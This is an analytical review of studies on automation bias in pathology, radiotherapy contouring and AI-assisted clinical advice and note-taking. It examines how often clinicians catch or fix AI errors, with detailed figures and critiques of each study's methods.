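The trade magazine The Pathologist describes the figure as 7 of every 100 cases in which the pathologist was right at first. The rate among those cases would be higher, because the 560 estimates also include answers that were wrong from the start and cases in which the advice was right, as do the 520 cases in Goddard's prescribing experiment. For example, if the AI was on the wrong side of the line for four of the 20 images, the experts saw wrong advice 112 times and gave up a right answer in 34% of those cases.

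The experts moved their estimates across the threshold that matters for the next step to agree with the AI 67 times. The change was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38, a net loss of nine right answers. Yet their estimates became more accurate on average, with the typical error falling from about 14 percentage points to 12. An AI can evidently make estimates more accurate overall and still do slightly more harm than good at that threshold.

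Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 27% one day could easily say 23% two weeks later. The experiment had no group that worked without the AI both times, so it can't show how many estimates would have crossed the cutoff anyway.

Rosbach and colleagues conclude from the 67 switches that pathologists were largely unwilling to accept advice that contradicted them. The same denominator problem weakens this conclusion. In many of the 560 cases, the pathologist and the AI were presumably on the same side of the line, so there was no contradictory advice to accept or reject.

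### Moving part of the way towards the AI

The experts tended to move towards the AI's number without adopting it outright. In the statistical model Rosbach and colleagues fitted, the final estimate was roughly 0.55 times the expert's own earlier estimate plus 0.44 times the AI's. An expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI figure of 60% would typically end up just under 40%. If 20% was right, the expert would then pass a sample unfit for sequencing, despite largely disagreeing with the AI.

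Giving the AI's number nearly equal weight can be reasonable, because averaging two independent opinions of similar quality usually improves accuracy. People tend to give advice too little weight, at about 30%. The experts also gave bad advice less weight than good advice, which is a better test of anchoring. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away.

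The 0.74 probably overstates how well the experts recognised good advice. A second look at an image tends to make an inaccurate first estimate more accurate. The AI's figure was closer to the truth in these cases, so some experts may have moved towards it just by looking again. A second look is less likely to explain the 0.30, which is therefore better evidence that wrong AI figures influenced experts whose first estimates were more accurate.

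Pathologists relied more on the AI under time pressure, giving its estimate a weight of 0.48 with a ten-second countdown and 0.41 without it. Wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure made these errors more severe, because the misled estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But with only 19 widely scattered estimates in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. The countdown is also an odd substitute for real deadlines, which come from the number of samples waiting.

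More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its number), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. Pathologists with over 15 years' experience therefore scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five, although only two participants were in the lowest band. The measure includes moves towards both right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show that experienced pathologists caught more errors. They may also have ignored more good advice.

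Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Their confidence may have led them to follow the AI, or they may have felt confident because its output matched their own judgement.

### When the AI repeats the expert's own mistake

False confirmation occurs when an expert makes an error and the AI reinforces it with a similar one. For example, a pathologist might estimate 40% for a sample whose true figure is 20%, then see an AI estimate of 45%. The AI's estimate seems to confirm the pathologist's, so the pathologist has less reason to look again.

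Rosbach and colleagues looked for this in estimates that were still more than five points off after the expert had seen the AI's estimate. For each extra point of initial disagreement between the expert and the AI, the final estimate was about 0.61 points further from the AI's. This is weak evidence on its own, because an expert who always moved 39% of the way toward the AI's estimate would produce the same pattern.

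The researchers therefore compared the weights directly. The AI's number had a weight of 0.60 when its error resembled the expert's, and 0.43 when the AI and the expert were more than 15 points apart. This fits false confirmation, but the margins of error are so wide that the difference could be chance. It is also hard to tell which number the expert followed when the two are close.

The difference in confidence is larger. Experts rated their confidence at 3.87 out of 5 when the AI made the same mistake as they did and at 3.24 when it disagreed with them. An expert who feels surer of a wrong number may be less likely to recount or ask a colleague. But part of the gap may come from the images, since a sample that looks straightforward could both make experts more confident and bring their estimates closer to the AI's.

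The countdown weakened the link between initial agreement and final agreement, from 0.65 to 0.56. Rosbach and colleagues had expected the link to grow stronger. They suggest that experts in a hurry probably relied more on all of the AI's advice, including advice that contradicted them. This explanation fits the anchoring results.

A larger trial shows more clearly how often people and AI fail on the same cases. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists at a hospital in Guangzhou diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without AI, four weeks apart and in random order. Among other things, they judged whether a tumour had started in the lung and whether tissue removed during an operation was cancerous. Their accuracy rose from 83.2% without the AI to 91.7% with it.

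The AI was wrong on 15 cases, which gave 120 readings with a wrong suggestion on screen. The table groups these readings by the answer the same pathologist gave without the AI.

| Answer without the AI | Readings | Right with the AI | Wrong with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 34 | 22 | 12 |
| Wrong | 86 | 4 | 82 |
| Total | 120 | 26 | 94 |

When the AI was wrong, pathologists still gave the right answer in 26 of 120 readings, a catch rate of 21.7%. They kept their answer in 22 of the 34 readings (65%) they had got right without the AI, but reached the right answer in only 4 of the 86 (5%) they had got wrong. Most of the AI's errors fell on cases that pathologists also found hard. Without the AI, they were right in 28% of these readings, compared with 83% of all readings. Guo and colleagues report that pathologists adopted the wrong suggestion in 77.5% of cases. This doesn't necessarily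 show blind trust, because in 81 of those 93 readings the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI.

Pathologists in this trial more often went wrong by rejecting the AI's right answer than by giving up their own. They kept a wrong diagnosis or chose another wrong one 324 times while the AI displayed the right answer, and they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 12 times. The false-overturn rate, which counts every reading where the AI was right and the pathologist ended up wrong, was about 6.7%. With a catch rate of 21.7%, review would reduce total errors only if the AI were wrong in more than about 24% of cases, and it was wrong in 2.3%. The pathologists did better with the AI than without it, but worse than if they had accepted all its answers.

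These results don't show that a hospital should remove the pathologist. The catch rate is imprecise because it is based on only 15 cases, and the AI was tested at a hospital that had supplied data for its development. On a related task, it was clearly less accurate with samples from two other hospitals. The trial also used questions with a fixed set of answers, so pathologists got no credit for noticing anything those answers didn't cover.

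All 15 errors were among the 242 cases on which the AI was least confident. The pathologists could not use this information because the screen did not show the AI's confidence.

### Missed cancers despite a low-confidence label

In a French experiment reported in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight pathologists from different hospitals examine 115 biopsy slides, mostly from the larynx (the voice box). Each pathologist read every slide once with AI and once without it, in random order and at least two weeks apart. They sorted the slides into normal tissue, low-grade dysplasia (mildly abnormal cells), high-grade dysplasia (a more serious precancerous change) and invasive carcinoma. In the readings with AI, the screen showed a suggested diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it, both as a percentage and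 as "high" or "low".

With the AI, the pathologists' sensitivity for carcinoma rose from 0.827 to 0.888. Eight pathologists each read 39 carcinoma slides, so the number of missed cancers fell from about 54 to 35 out of 312 readings.

Of those 35 misses, 19 were on six slides that the AI had also got wrong, all labelled low confidence. Some of these slides had been cut at an angle or contained crushed tissue, and one had cancer beneath a normal-looking surface. The AI's sensitivity of 0.846 implies that these six were the only carcinomas it missed. The pathologists therefore had 48 chances to catch a cancer the AI had missed, and they did so 29 times, or about 60%. This is much higher than in Guangzhou. The low-confidence label may have helped, but the experiment had no version without the label for comparison.

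In 14 of the 19 shared misses, the same pathologist had also missed the cancer without the AI. The other five are the likely cases of harm, since the pathologist had found the cancer alone but missed it with the AI. Total misses still fell by 19, so the AI must have helped pathologists find a cancer they had missed alone at least 24 times. The benefit and the harm fall on different patients, so the average improvement does not help a patient whose cancer the pathologist missed only when using the AI.

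Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that less experienced pathologists ignored the confidence score. Two readers, one newly qualified and one who did not specialise in head and neck disease, accepted the AI's low-confidence suggestions of normal tissue or low-grade dysplasia on slides that showed cancer. A head and neck specialist also accepted a low-confidence suggestion, but of high-grade dysplasia, which was a less dangerous mistake. Another specialist rejected a suggestion of low-grade dysplasia and chose high-grade, which was closer to the correct diagnosis but still wrong.

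That account is plausible, but it rests on five readings by four people. The study did not record whether anyone looked at the score, so a reader may have seen the warning and decided the AI was probably right anyway. Even a specialist followed a low-confidence suggestion, accepting a diagnosis of high-grade dysplasia.

Pathologists also ignored high-confidence AI results. In the remaining missed cancers, the AI had correctly identified carcinoma, but the pathologists called it high-grade dysplasia. The paper reports 15 of these cases, 12 labelled high confidence, although subtracting the other 19 missed cancers from the total of 35 leaves 16. Pathologists therefore missed more cancers by overruling correct, high-confidence AI results than by giving up their own correct diagnosis for an incorrect, low-confidence one.

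Across all four diagnoses, the AI improved the pathologists' agreement with the reference diagnoses only where its confidence was high. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their score rose from 0.73 to 0.81 on high-confidence slides, but only from 0.52 to 0.53 on low-confidence slides. A low confidence score therefore identified the slides on which the AI was little help, but it didn't indicate the right diagnosis.

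An earlier experiment tested more general information about the AI. In *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions*, Meyer, Khademi and colleagues (2022) asked 116 pathologists and pathology students to grade 12 prostate biopsies. They compared grading without AI, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus an explanation of the algorithm's accuracy and how it reached its decisions. Accuracy was 87% without AI and 92% with it, and the explanation made no significant difference. Participants' reliance on the AI was related to how useful they believed AI is in general, but not to their opinion of this tool. An overall accuracy rate is the same for every biopsy, so it gives a pathologist no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another.

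## How much of a wrong contour or treatment-planning input do clinicians fix?

When physicians edit a wrong tumour outline, they tend to move it in the right direction but not far enough. In a 2026 experiment, about 70% of the original error, measured in millimetres, remained after editing. Radiotherapy is a good field for studying correction because physicians routinely edit outlines, and any error they leave affects the radiation dose.

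### From scan to dose

The goal of radiotherapy is to give a tumour enough radiation to kill it while sparing nearby organs. Treatment planning has five main steps, and software can now automate much of it.

1. A CT scan records the patient's anatomy.
2. An oncologist prescribes a dose and chooses the regions to treat, such as the prostate and nearby lymph nodes.
3. Clinicians or an AI outline those regions, and the organs to spare, on each slice of the scan. Clinicians call these outlines contours. The target contour takes in the visible tumour and nearby tissue that may contain microscopic cancer.
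4. The planner adds a margin of several millimetres around the target, because organs move and patients never lie in exactly the same position twice.
5. A program calculates how to aim the beams so that the enlarged target gets the prescribed dose and the organs stay below their limits.

The treatment-planning program aims the beams using only the contours and margins. If a contour misses the edge of the tumour by 8 mm, the beams will miss it too. The plan can still look perfect, because the program measures the dose inside the same wrong contour.

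Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, measured the effect of a wrong margin on automated prostate plans. They entered a margin of 3 mm where the protocol called for 4 to 6 mm. The plans met their dose goals for the target as entered, but not for the correct target. There, the dose reaching at least 98% of the prostate region fell from a median of 59.0 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) to 56.2, below the goal of 57. In the lymph nodes it fell from 44.9 to 41.8, below the goal of 44.65.

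Clinicians rarely leave an AI's contours as they are. In *Prospects for daily online adaptive radiotherapy via ethos for prostate cancer patients*, where clinicians updated the plan at every session, the automatic contours needed changes in 96% of 250 sessions, though most changes were small. Because clinicians often correct a contour only partly, the share of the error that remains is a more useful measure than the catch rate. This share is the edited contour's distance from the right position divided by the original contour's distance. If a contour starts 10 mm off and ends 7 mm off, the remaining share is 70%.

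### Thirteen physicians and the same bladders

The bladder changes shape as it fills, so a target contour drawn last week may not fit today. In online adaptive radiotherapy, a physician corrects the contour on a new scan while the patient waits on the treatment table. *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) tested how well physicians at University Hospital Essen make these corrections.

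The AI outlined the bladder and rectum on the new scan, but not the target. Those organ outlines then guided image registration, which estimates how tissue has shifted between two scans and moves the old target contour to match. The researchers used two such registration methods and a third that copied the old contour onto the new scan without reshaping it.

From 213 treatment sessions, the researchers picked ten in which the two registration methods disagreed by more than 5 mm on part of the target's surface. This gave them 13 test patches, each near a landmark, such as the pubic bone, that let them work out where the contour belonged without a new drawing. Thirteen physicians then adjusted the contours in three sittings. They saw the old scan with its approved contour beside the new scan, but didn't know which method had produced the contour they were editing. They had up to 100 minutes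 for every ten cases.

The main analysis compared 169 pairs of edits. Each pair was one physician's edits of the same patch, one for each registration method. In 151 pairs (89%), the contour that started further from the right position also ended further from it. Physicians made the larger adjustment to the worse starting contour in 119 pairs, so they evidently often recognised that it needed more work but still corrected it too little.

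According to the researchers' statistical model, physicians left an average of 70% of the displacement uncorrected. The figure of 151 doesn't measure this, since a physician who removed most of every error could still leave the contour that started out worse slightly worse than the other. The best physician left 43% of the displacement, and the least effective removed none. Physicians with two to four years of contouring experience left about 13 percentage points less than those with under two years, but those with over four years did no better than those with two to four.

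The experiment is strong evidence that the starting contour influenced the final one, because the same physicians edited the same scans from different starting points. The physicians weren't necessarily careless, since a scan cannot show microscopic cancer. The right edge of the target is therefore often invisible, and a physician may reasonably leave a line that looks plausible. The pathologists who moved only part of the way from their own tumour-cell percentage towards the AI's faced similar uncertainty. Nobody in Essen drew the contours from scratch, so the study can't show how close the physicians would have come without a starting contour.

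When the researchers used an algorithm to combine all the edited versions of each contour into a consensus, 62% of the error remained, which is not statistically different from the 70% that remained after individual editing. Averaging cancels mistakes that differ from person to person, but these physicians had all started from the same wrong line. Reviewing in sequence might work better. If a second physician edited the first one's result and removed 30% of the remaining error, about half of the original error would be left (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), though the study did not test this.

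The 70% figure may not apply to a whole contour, because the researchers chose places where the software performed poorly. On the rest of the surface, the two registration methods differed by a median of only 1.83 mm, and about 75% of that difference remained after editing. There was no known right answer for those areas, and physicians may have seen little reason to fix such small differences.

The physicians also didn't know the patients, as can happen in practice. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis*, an assessment of AI-driven adaptive radiotherapy after a year of use, ranked a stand-in physician's unfamiliarity with the details of the patient's contours as the top risk.

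### What the remaining error does to the dose

Guberina and colleagues also estimated the dose in the small volumes that the wrong contours had left out. There were only 13 of these. With a 3 mm margin and no editing, five (38%) would have received less than 95% of the intended dose, on a measure that gives extra weight to underdosed spots. With the physicians' consensus contour, three (23%) would have. Wider margins helped more, reducing the number to two (15%) at 5 mm and one (8%) at 7 mm.

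Wider margins expose more of the healthy bladder and bowel to radiation. One of the main reasons to adapt the plan at each session is to make the margins smaller, so incomplete correction removes part of the benefit.

The harm to any one patient may be slight, since the median volume left out after editing was 1.4% of the target. The effects of these errors will partly even out over the course of treatment if the errors fall in different places from one session to the next, but not if the software makes the same mistake every time.

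### Agreement without accuracy

Researchers often judge contouring by how closely different experts agree. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* (Darby, Kilgour and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies in which clinicians edited automatic contours. Nearly all found that clinicians agreed more when editing than when drawing by hand. But clinicians who start from the same contour and change little will agree even if that contour is wrong. Only one of the 25 studies explicitly assessed automation bias.

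*Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) tested two oncologists, each with over ten years' experience. They contoured the prostate by hand and, two months later, edited contours from a commercial AI. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the overlap between the two oncologists' contours rose from 0.78 by hand to 0.89 with the AI. But their edited contours overlapped less than their hand-drawn ones with a reference contour that three experts had agreed on.

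| Overlap with the expert reference | First oncologist | Second oncologist |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn by hand | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| AI contour after editing | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| AI contour before editing | 0.74 | 0.74 |

By a rough calculation, editing closed about two-thirds of the gap between the AI's accuracy and the oncologists' own. This looks better than the Essen result, but it is based on overlap, which can be high even when one edge of a contour is badly wrong. On a measure of the largest boundary errors, the second oncologist's edited contours were 11.8 mm from the reference, compared with 9.7 mm for the unedited AI contours and 5.4 mm for the oncologist's own drawings.

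The edited contours of the bladder and the tops of the thigh bones, which have clearer edges, overlapped with the reference about as well as the hand-drawn ones or slightly better. The problem was mainly in the prostate and, for one of the oncologists, the rectum.

Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may have deliberately accepted contours they considered good enough, which would be a decision about time rather than a bias. Their dose results seem to support this, because when planners made a new plan for each set of contours, all the plans met the hospital's criteria. However, the researchers appear to have checked each plan against the contours used to make it, and a plan can pass that test even if the contours are wrong.

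In another of their tests, they applied a plan made for the expert reference to the other contours. The edited AI targets sometimes appeared to receive a better dose than the hand-drawn ones because the edited targets were too small in the middle of the prostate, and a smaller target is easier to cover.

An older study found no clear harm from editing automatic contours instead of drawing them by hand. In *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool*, oncologists judged whether hand-drawn and edited contours of 96 pelvic structures were acceptable. They accepted only the edited contour for eight structures and only the hand-drawn one for four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They accepted both for 81 structures, but a yes-or-no judgement would probably miss a shift of a few millimetres.

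Clinicians may also edit less as they get used to a system. Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues, in *Detecting automation bias in AI autocontouring*, followed more than 400 patients at a cancer centre in Cyprus. For 13 of 14 structures, radiographers changed the AI's contours less in routine work than staff had when the centre first tested the software. After the researchers showed the radiographers these findings, one radiographer began editing far more over the next ten days. The decline suggests automation bias but doesn't prove it. The poster compares edited contours only with the AI's originals, so the radiographers may have stopped making unnecessary changes. Two of the researchers work for the company Inpictura.

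### Planted errors at each planning step

Staff have to check more than contours. In *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow*, by De Kerf, Barragán-Montero and colleagues, eight European centres rated the risks of a hypothetical system that would automate planning up to a final human review. They gave that review the highest average risk score of any step. De Kerf and colleagues argue that reviewers mainly need to catch medium-sized errors, because large ones are easy to see and small ones do little harm.

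An experiment at MD Anderson Cancer Center suggests that reviewers can miss large errors too. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) planted errors at three steps of the Radiation Planning Assistant, an automated system meant for clinics with few specialists. Some errors imitated mistakes by the software, and others imitated mistakes by its users. The researchers told reviewers only that they were testing how easy the system was to use.

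| Reviewers and task | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Four residents checking prescriptions, original layout | 6 of 8 |
| Five new residents, revised layout | 10 of 10 |
| Five radiation therapists checking CT scans | 13 of 15 |
| First physicist checking contours | 1 of 2 |
| Remaining three physicists, after a restart | 0 of 3 |

Four residents compared each patient's prescription with the form that the software would use. All of them noticed a wrong dose, but two missed a wrong choice of lymph nodes, which the form showed in a dense list. The researchers reorganised the list by left and right side, and five new residents found all the errors. The new layout makes sense and these residents preferred it, but with so few people the improvement could be due to chance.

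The therapists looked for scans that cut off part of the body and for wrongly placed reference points. Four of the five therapists caught all three errors. The fifth described all three aloud and understood the danger but was distracted by something nearby and approved every scan. In the paper's table, this therapist has one catch out of three, which makes the average 87%, but the abstract reports 83%. If an error counts as caught only when the therapist rejected the scan, the rate was 12 of 15, or 80%.

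In the physicists' test, the first physicist reviewed ten sets of contours and found one of two errors. However, a software bug had caused the system to report that nobody had edited the contours, although the researchers had deleted several slices. After this first review, they fixed the bug and started again with five patients and one error, a target with missing slices. None of the remaining physicists noticed it. The abstract omits the first physicist's result and reports only that physicists found no errors.

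A target with gaps is a fairly obvious mistake, and the software was supposed to warn about large edits. But the physicists also had to upload files and match organ names, and they often saw approval as a way to move the plan along. Several said that contouring was not part of their job and that they were uncomfortable questioning the software or the physician. The result therefore reflects giving the check to the wrong people more than it reflects physicists' ability to see errors.

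Participants' confidence did not indicate who had missed something. The first physicist, the distracted therapist and one of the residents who missed the lymph-node error all rated their confidence at 5 out of 5, while the two residents who found both errors rated theirs at 4.

Physicists did better when the researchers asked them directly to check for safety. In *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022), eight physicists reviewing plans from the same system in their usual way found 27 of 40 planted errors (68%), close to the 63% and 67% that the paper cites from earlier research on physicists' plan reviews. One of those earlier studies found that physics review combined with other checks, including physician and therapist reviews and dose measurements, caught 97% of errors. Those checks examine the plan in different ways, whereas the Essen physicians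 all edited the same contours.

Margins were harder to check. Court and colleagues had five physicists review 20 automated plans, four of which had the wrong margin. Two physicists never commented on margins and so missed all four errors. The other three found all four, but also wrongly flagged 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 plans with correct margins. Two of these three had measured the margins by hand, which is difficult on a three-dimensional shape. The third had recreated the margins in another planning program, and planning programs differ slightly in how they expand contours.

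Adding "NonStandardMargin" to the names of the wrong targets in half the plans made no difference. A false flag does less harm than a wrong margin, because it only sends the plan back for another check. But if one margin in 100 were wrong, these three physicists would raise about 64 false flags for every real error.

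## How often do doctors remove errors from AI-written advice and notes?

Few studies count how many errors doctors remove from AI-written text, and their results vary widely. In Kenyan clinics, 67 of 115 harmful AI recommendations ended up in the patient's final record. In a simulation at a hospital in Seoul, five of six physicians deleted a procedure that an AI had invented. Most other research counts the errors in the AI-written text or compares the quality of doctors' work with and without that text, which is only indirect evidence of correction.

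### Why text is harder to check than a mark on an image

A radiologist can check an AI's mark on a scan by looking at that one spot. A page from a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is harder to check because it may contain dozens of claims, and the wrong ones read as smoothly as the right ones. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a consultation note in which an AI replaced Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, with cetirizine, an antihistamine. A doctor skimming the note could easily miss the change because both are ordinary treatments with similar names.

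Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident wording makes automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly.

Omissions are even harder to catch. When software misses a tumour, the radiologist can still find it on the scan, but when an AI leaves an allergy out of a note, the doctor has to remember that the patient mentioned it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested AI advice on 100 cases that primary care doctors might send to a specialist. Omissions made up more than 80% of the potentially severe errors. The paper points out that an incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one.

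A doctor who was in the room can check an AI-written note against their memory of the visit, at least for a few hours. Checking AI-written advice takes medical knowledge, and doctors often ask for advice because they lack that knowledge.

### Planted errors in diagnostic advice

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half of the physicians recommendations without errors and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

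Three physicians then scored the participants' reasoning without knowing which advice each participant had received. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Participants put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed set.

These averages understate the effect of wrong advice because they include the three cases in which the advice was correct. If the two groups did equally well on those three, physicians in the flawed-advice group ranked the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% did as well as the group with error-free advice, those who read the wrong advice were right in about half of the cases with errors.

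Because no group worked without AI, the gap between the groups combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of the help that right advice gave the other group. It therefore doesn't directly measure how often physicians caught errors. The physicians' 20 hours of training did not prevent these errors but may have reduced them. The trial could not test this because it included no untrained physicians. In a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, cues about the advice's likely accuracy raised scores by 7.6 points.

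### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and often have no senior colleague to consult. In February 2024, Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. In the original version, clinicians clicked a button during a visit to have a language model comment on their notes or treatment plan.

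In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The panel found that the AI's guidance followed local guidelines in 1,455 records (99%), but that it included actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). At least 101 records therefore contained harmful recommendations even though the panel judged that the guidance followed local guidelines.

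Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared in the final documentation. Clinicians left their documentation unmodified in 917 visits (62%), so many of the other 48 may have stayed out of the record only because the clinician changed nothing. Clinicians could have caught anywhere from zero to 42% of the harmful recommendations.

Even the 62% is uncertain, because the reported figures conflict. The researchers report that the AI's advice led clinicians to remove all the risk from their original notes in 118 visits, or 12.1% of amended cases. That would mean about 975 amended cases, but subtracting 917 from 1,469 leaves only 552.

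The 118 repairs outnumber the 67 harmful recommendations that reached the record, so the tool may well have done more good than harm, depending on how serious each case was. But the final record shows only what the clinician wrote, which is not always what the patient received.

Penda's own staff had judged the tool safer than the later panel did. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal audit of 100 random cases from the tool's early months, which found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of cases had contained harmful advice by the auditors' standard, the chance of finding none in 100 would have been well below one in a thousand. The auditors and the panel must have applied different standards, or the advice must have changed between the two reviews.

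The audit also found many cases in which clinicians did not act on correct, useful advice. Clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits. In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that runs automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record, the language model checks it and shows one of three signals. Green means no concern. Yellow marks a moderate concern that the clinician can choose to read. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician does not have to change anything.

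The timing of the check mattered. Penda had considered running it only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable taking it back.

Korom and colleagues studied the new version in 39,849 visits. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the model ran silently, so the researchers could see which warnings it would have given. Their main measure of clinicians' response was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last rating of at least one section was still red.

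In the first month, this rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the warnings than among those who did not. Clinicians were evidently acknowledging warnings just to get to the next screen. Penda then began coaching clinicians, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and told each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate then fell substantially. The share of visits that triggered any red warning also fell, from 45% to 35% over the study, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid the problems in advance.

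However, the left-in-red rate measures how far clinicians satisfy the AI, not how well they correct it. Rejecting a wrong warning raises the rate, so coaching clinicians to lower it could lead them to obey more wrong warnings as well as more correct ones.

To find out whether care improved, 108 physicians rated 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had it. The raters saw only the written record, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

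In a later randomised trial (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had the new version. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data fit anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible, because so few patients in either group did badly that the trial was too small to detect modest differences.

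The trial also shows how clinicians respond to mostly reliable advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings. It rated 918 as safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Since the panel rated only 82 pieces as neutral, unsafe or inappropriate, clinicians must have rejected at least 150 that it rated safe and appropriate.

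The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified cases they had followed it at least in part. Because so little of the advice in the sample was unsafe, the panel's usual complaint was presumably that the clinician had followed too little of it. Some clinicians may have had reasons that the record did not show, such as a patient who could not afford a test.

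### Good advice that doctors leave out

American physicians with access to a much newer model also left out a lot of good advice. In a randomised part of the NOHARM study, Wu and colleagues asked 101 generalist physicians to write management plans for cases based on real questions from primary care doctors to specialists. Each physician handled two cases with conventional references only, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, by how much each would help or harm the patient.

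Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, and the gap was larger between those who used it and those who did not. But assisted physicians scored lower than leading models working alone. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the AI per case, and the transcripts contain many appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out of their plans.

The physicians repaired some of GPT-5.4's omissions by including appropriate actions it had not suggested. But Wu and colleagues calculate that if the physicians had added all of the AI's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did by selecting among them, and higher than the AI. The pathologists in Guangzhou also lost more by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones.

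The scoring probably exaggerates the loss. An automatic grader compared each plan with the specialists' list and often counted an action as missing when the physician had implied it but not written it down. Many omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which some physicians may not have considered part of the answer. The study also used difficult outpatient questions, on which generalists had the most to gain from help.

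Accepting every AI recommendation would also be risky. Across 20 language models and four specialised medical products, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was better than no action. To improve on a good model, a physician has to find the few dangerous recommendations and think of the missing ones, while keeping nearly everything else.

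Doctors in routine care may take very little from an AI's text. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world randomised trial, compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's assistance. A computer classifier could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They take this as strong evidence that doctors did not simply copy the AI. However, the results are equally consistent with doctors ignoring the chatbot or already agreeing with it, and such a comparison would not detect an occasional copied error.

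### Errors in the notes that doctors sign

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note for the doctor to check and sign. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that England's National Health Service uses 27 such products and that none is regulated as a medical device. Healthwatch England, the patients' watchdog, found that scribes had recorded drugs and diagnoses incorrectly.

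Fox and colleagues made the most detailed recent count of these errors. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. An AI model searched each note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors. The researchers discarded the less important ones and had two AI models try to refute the remaining 5,898. A third model settled disagreements. The researchers kept 618 findings, including some duplicates. Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) had at least one of these findings.

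Some errors were serious. One scribe halved a patient's dose of paracetamol. Another recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In one of those calls, the doctor had said that an examination was not possible.

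The scribes had no access to patient records, which would normally supply a name and the date of the visit. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

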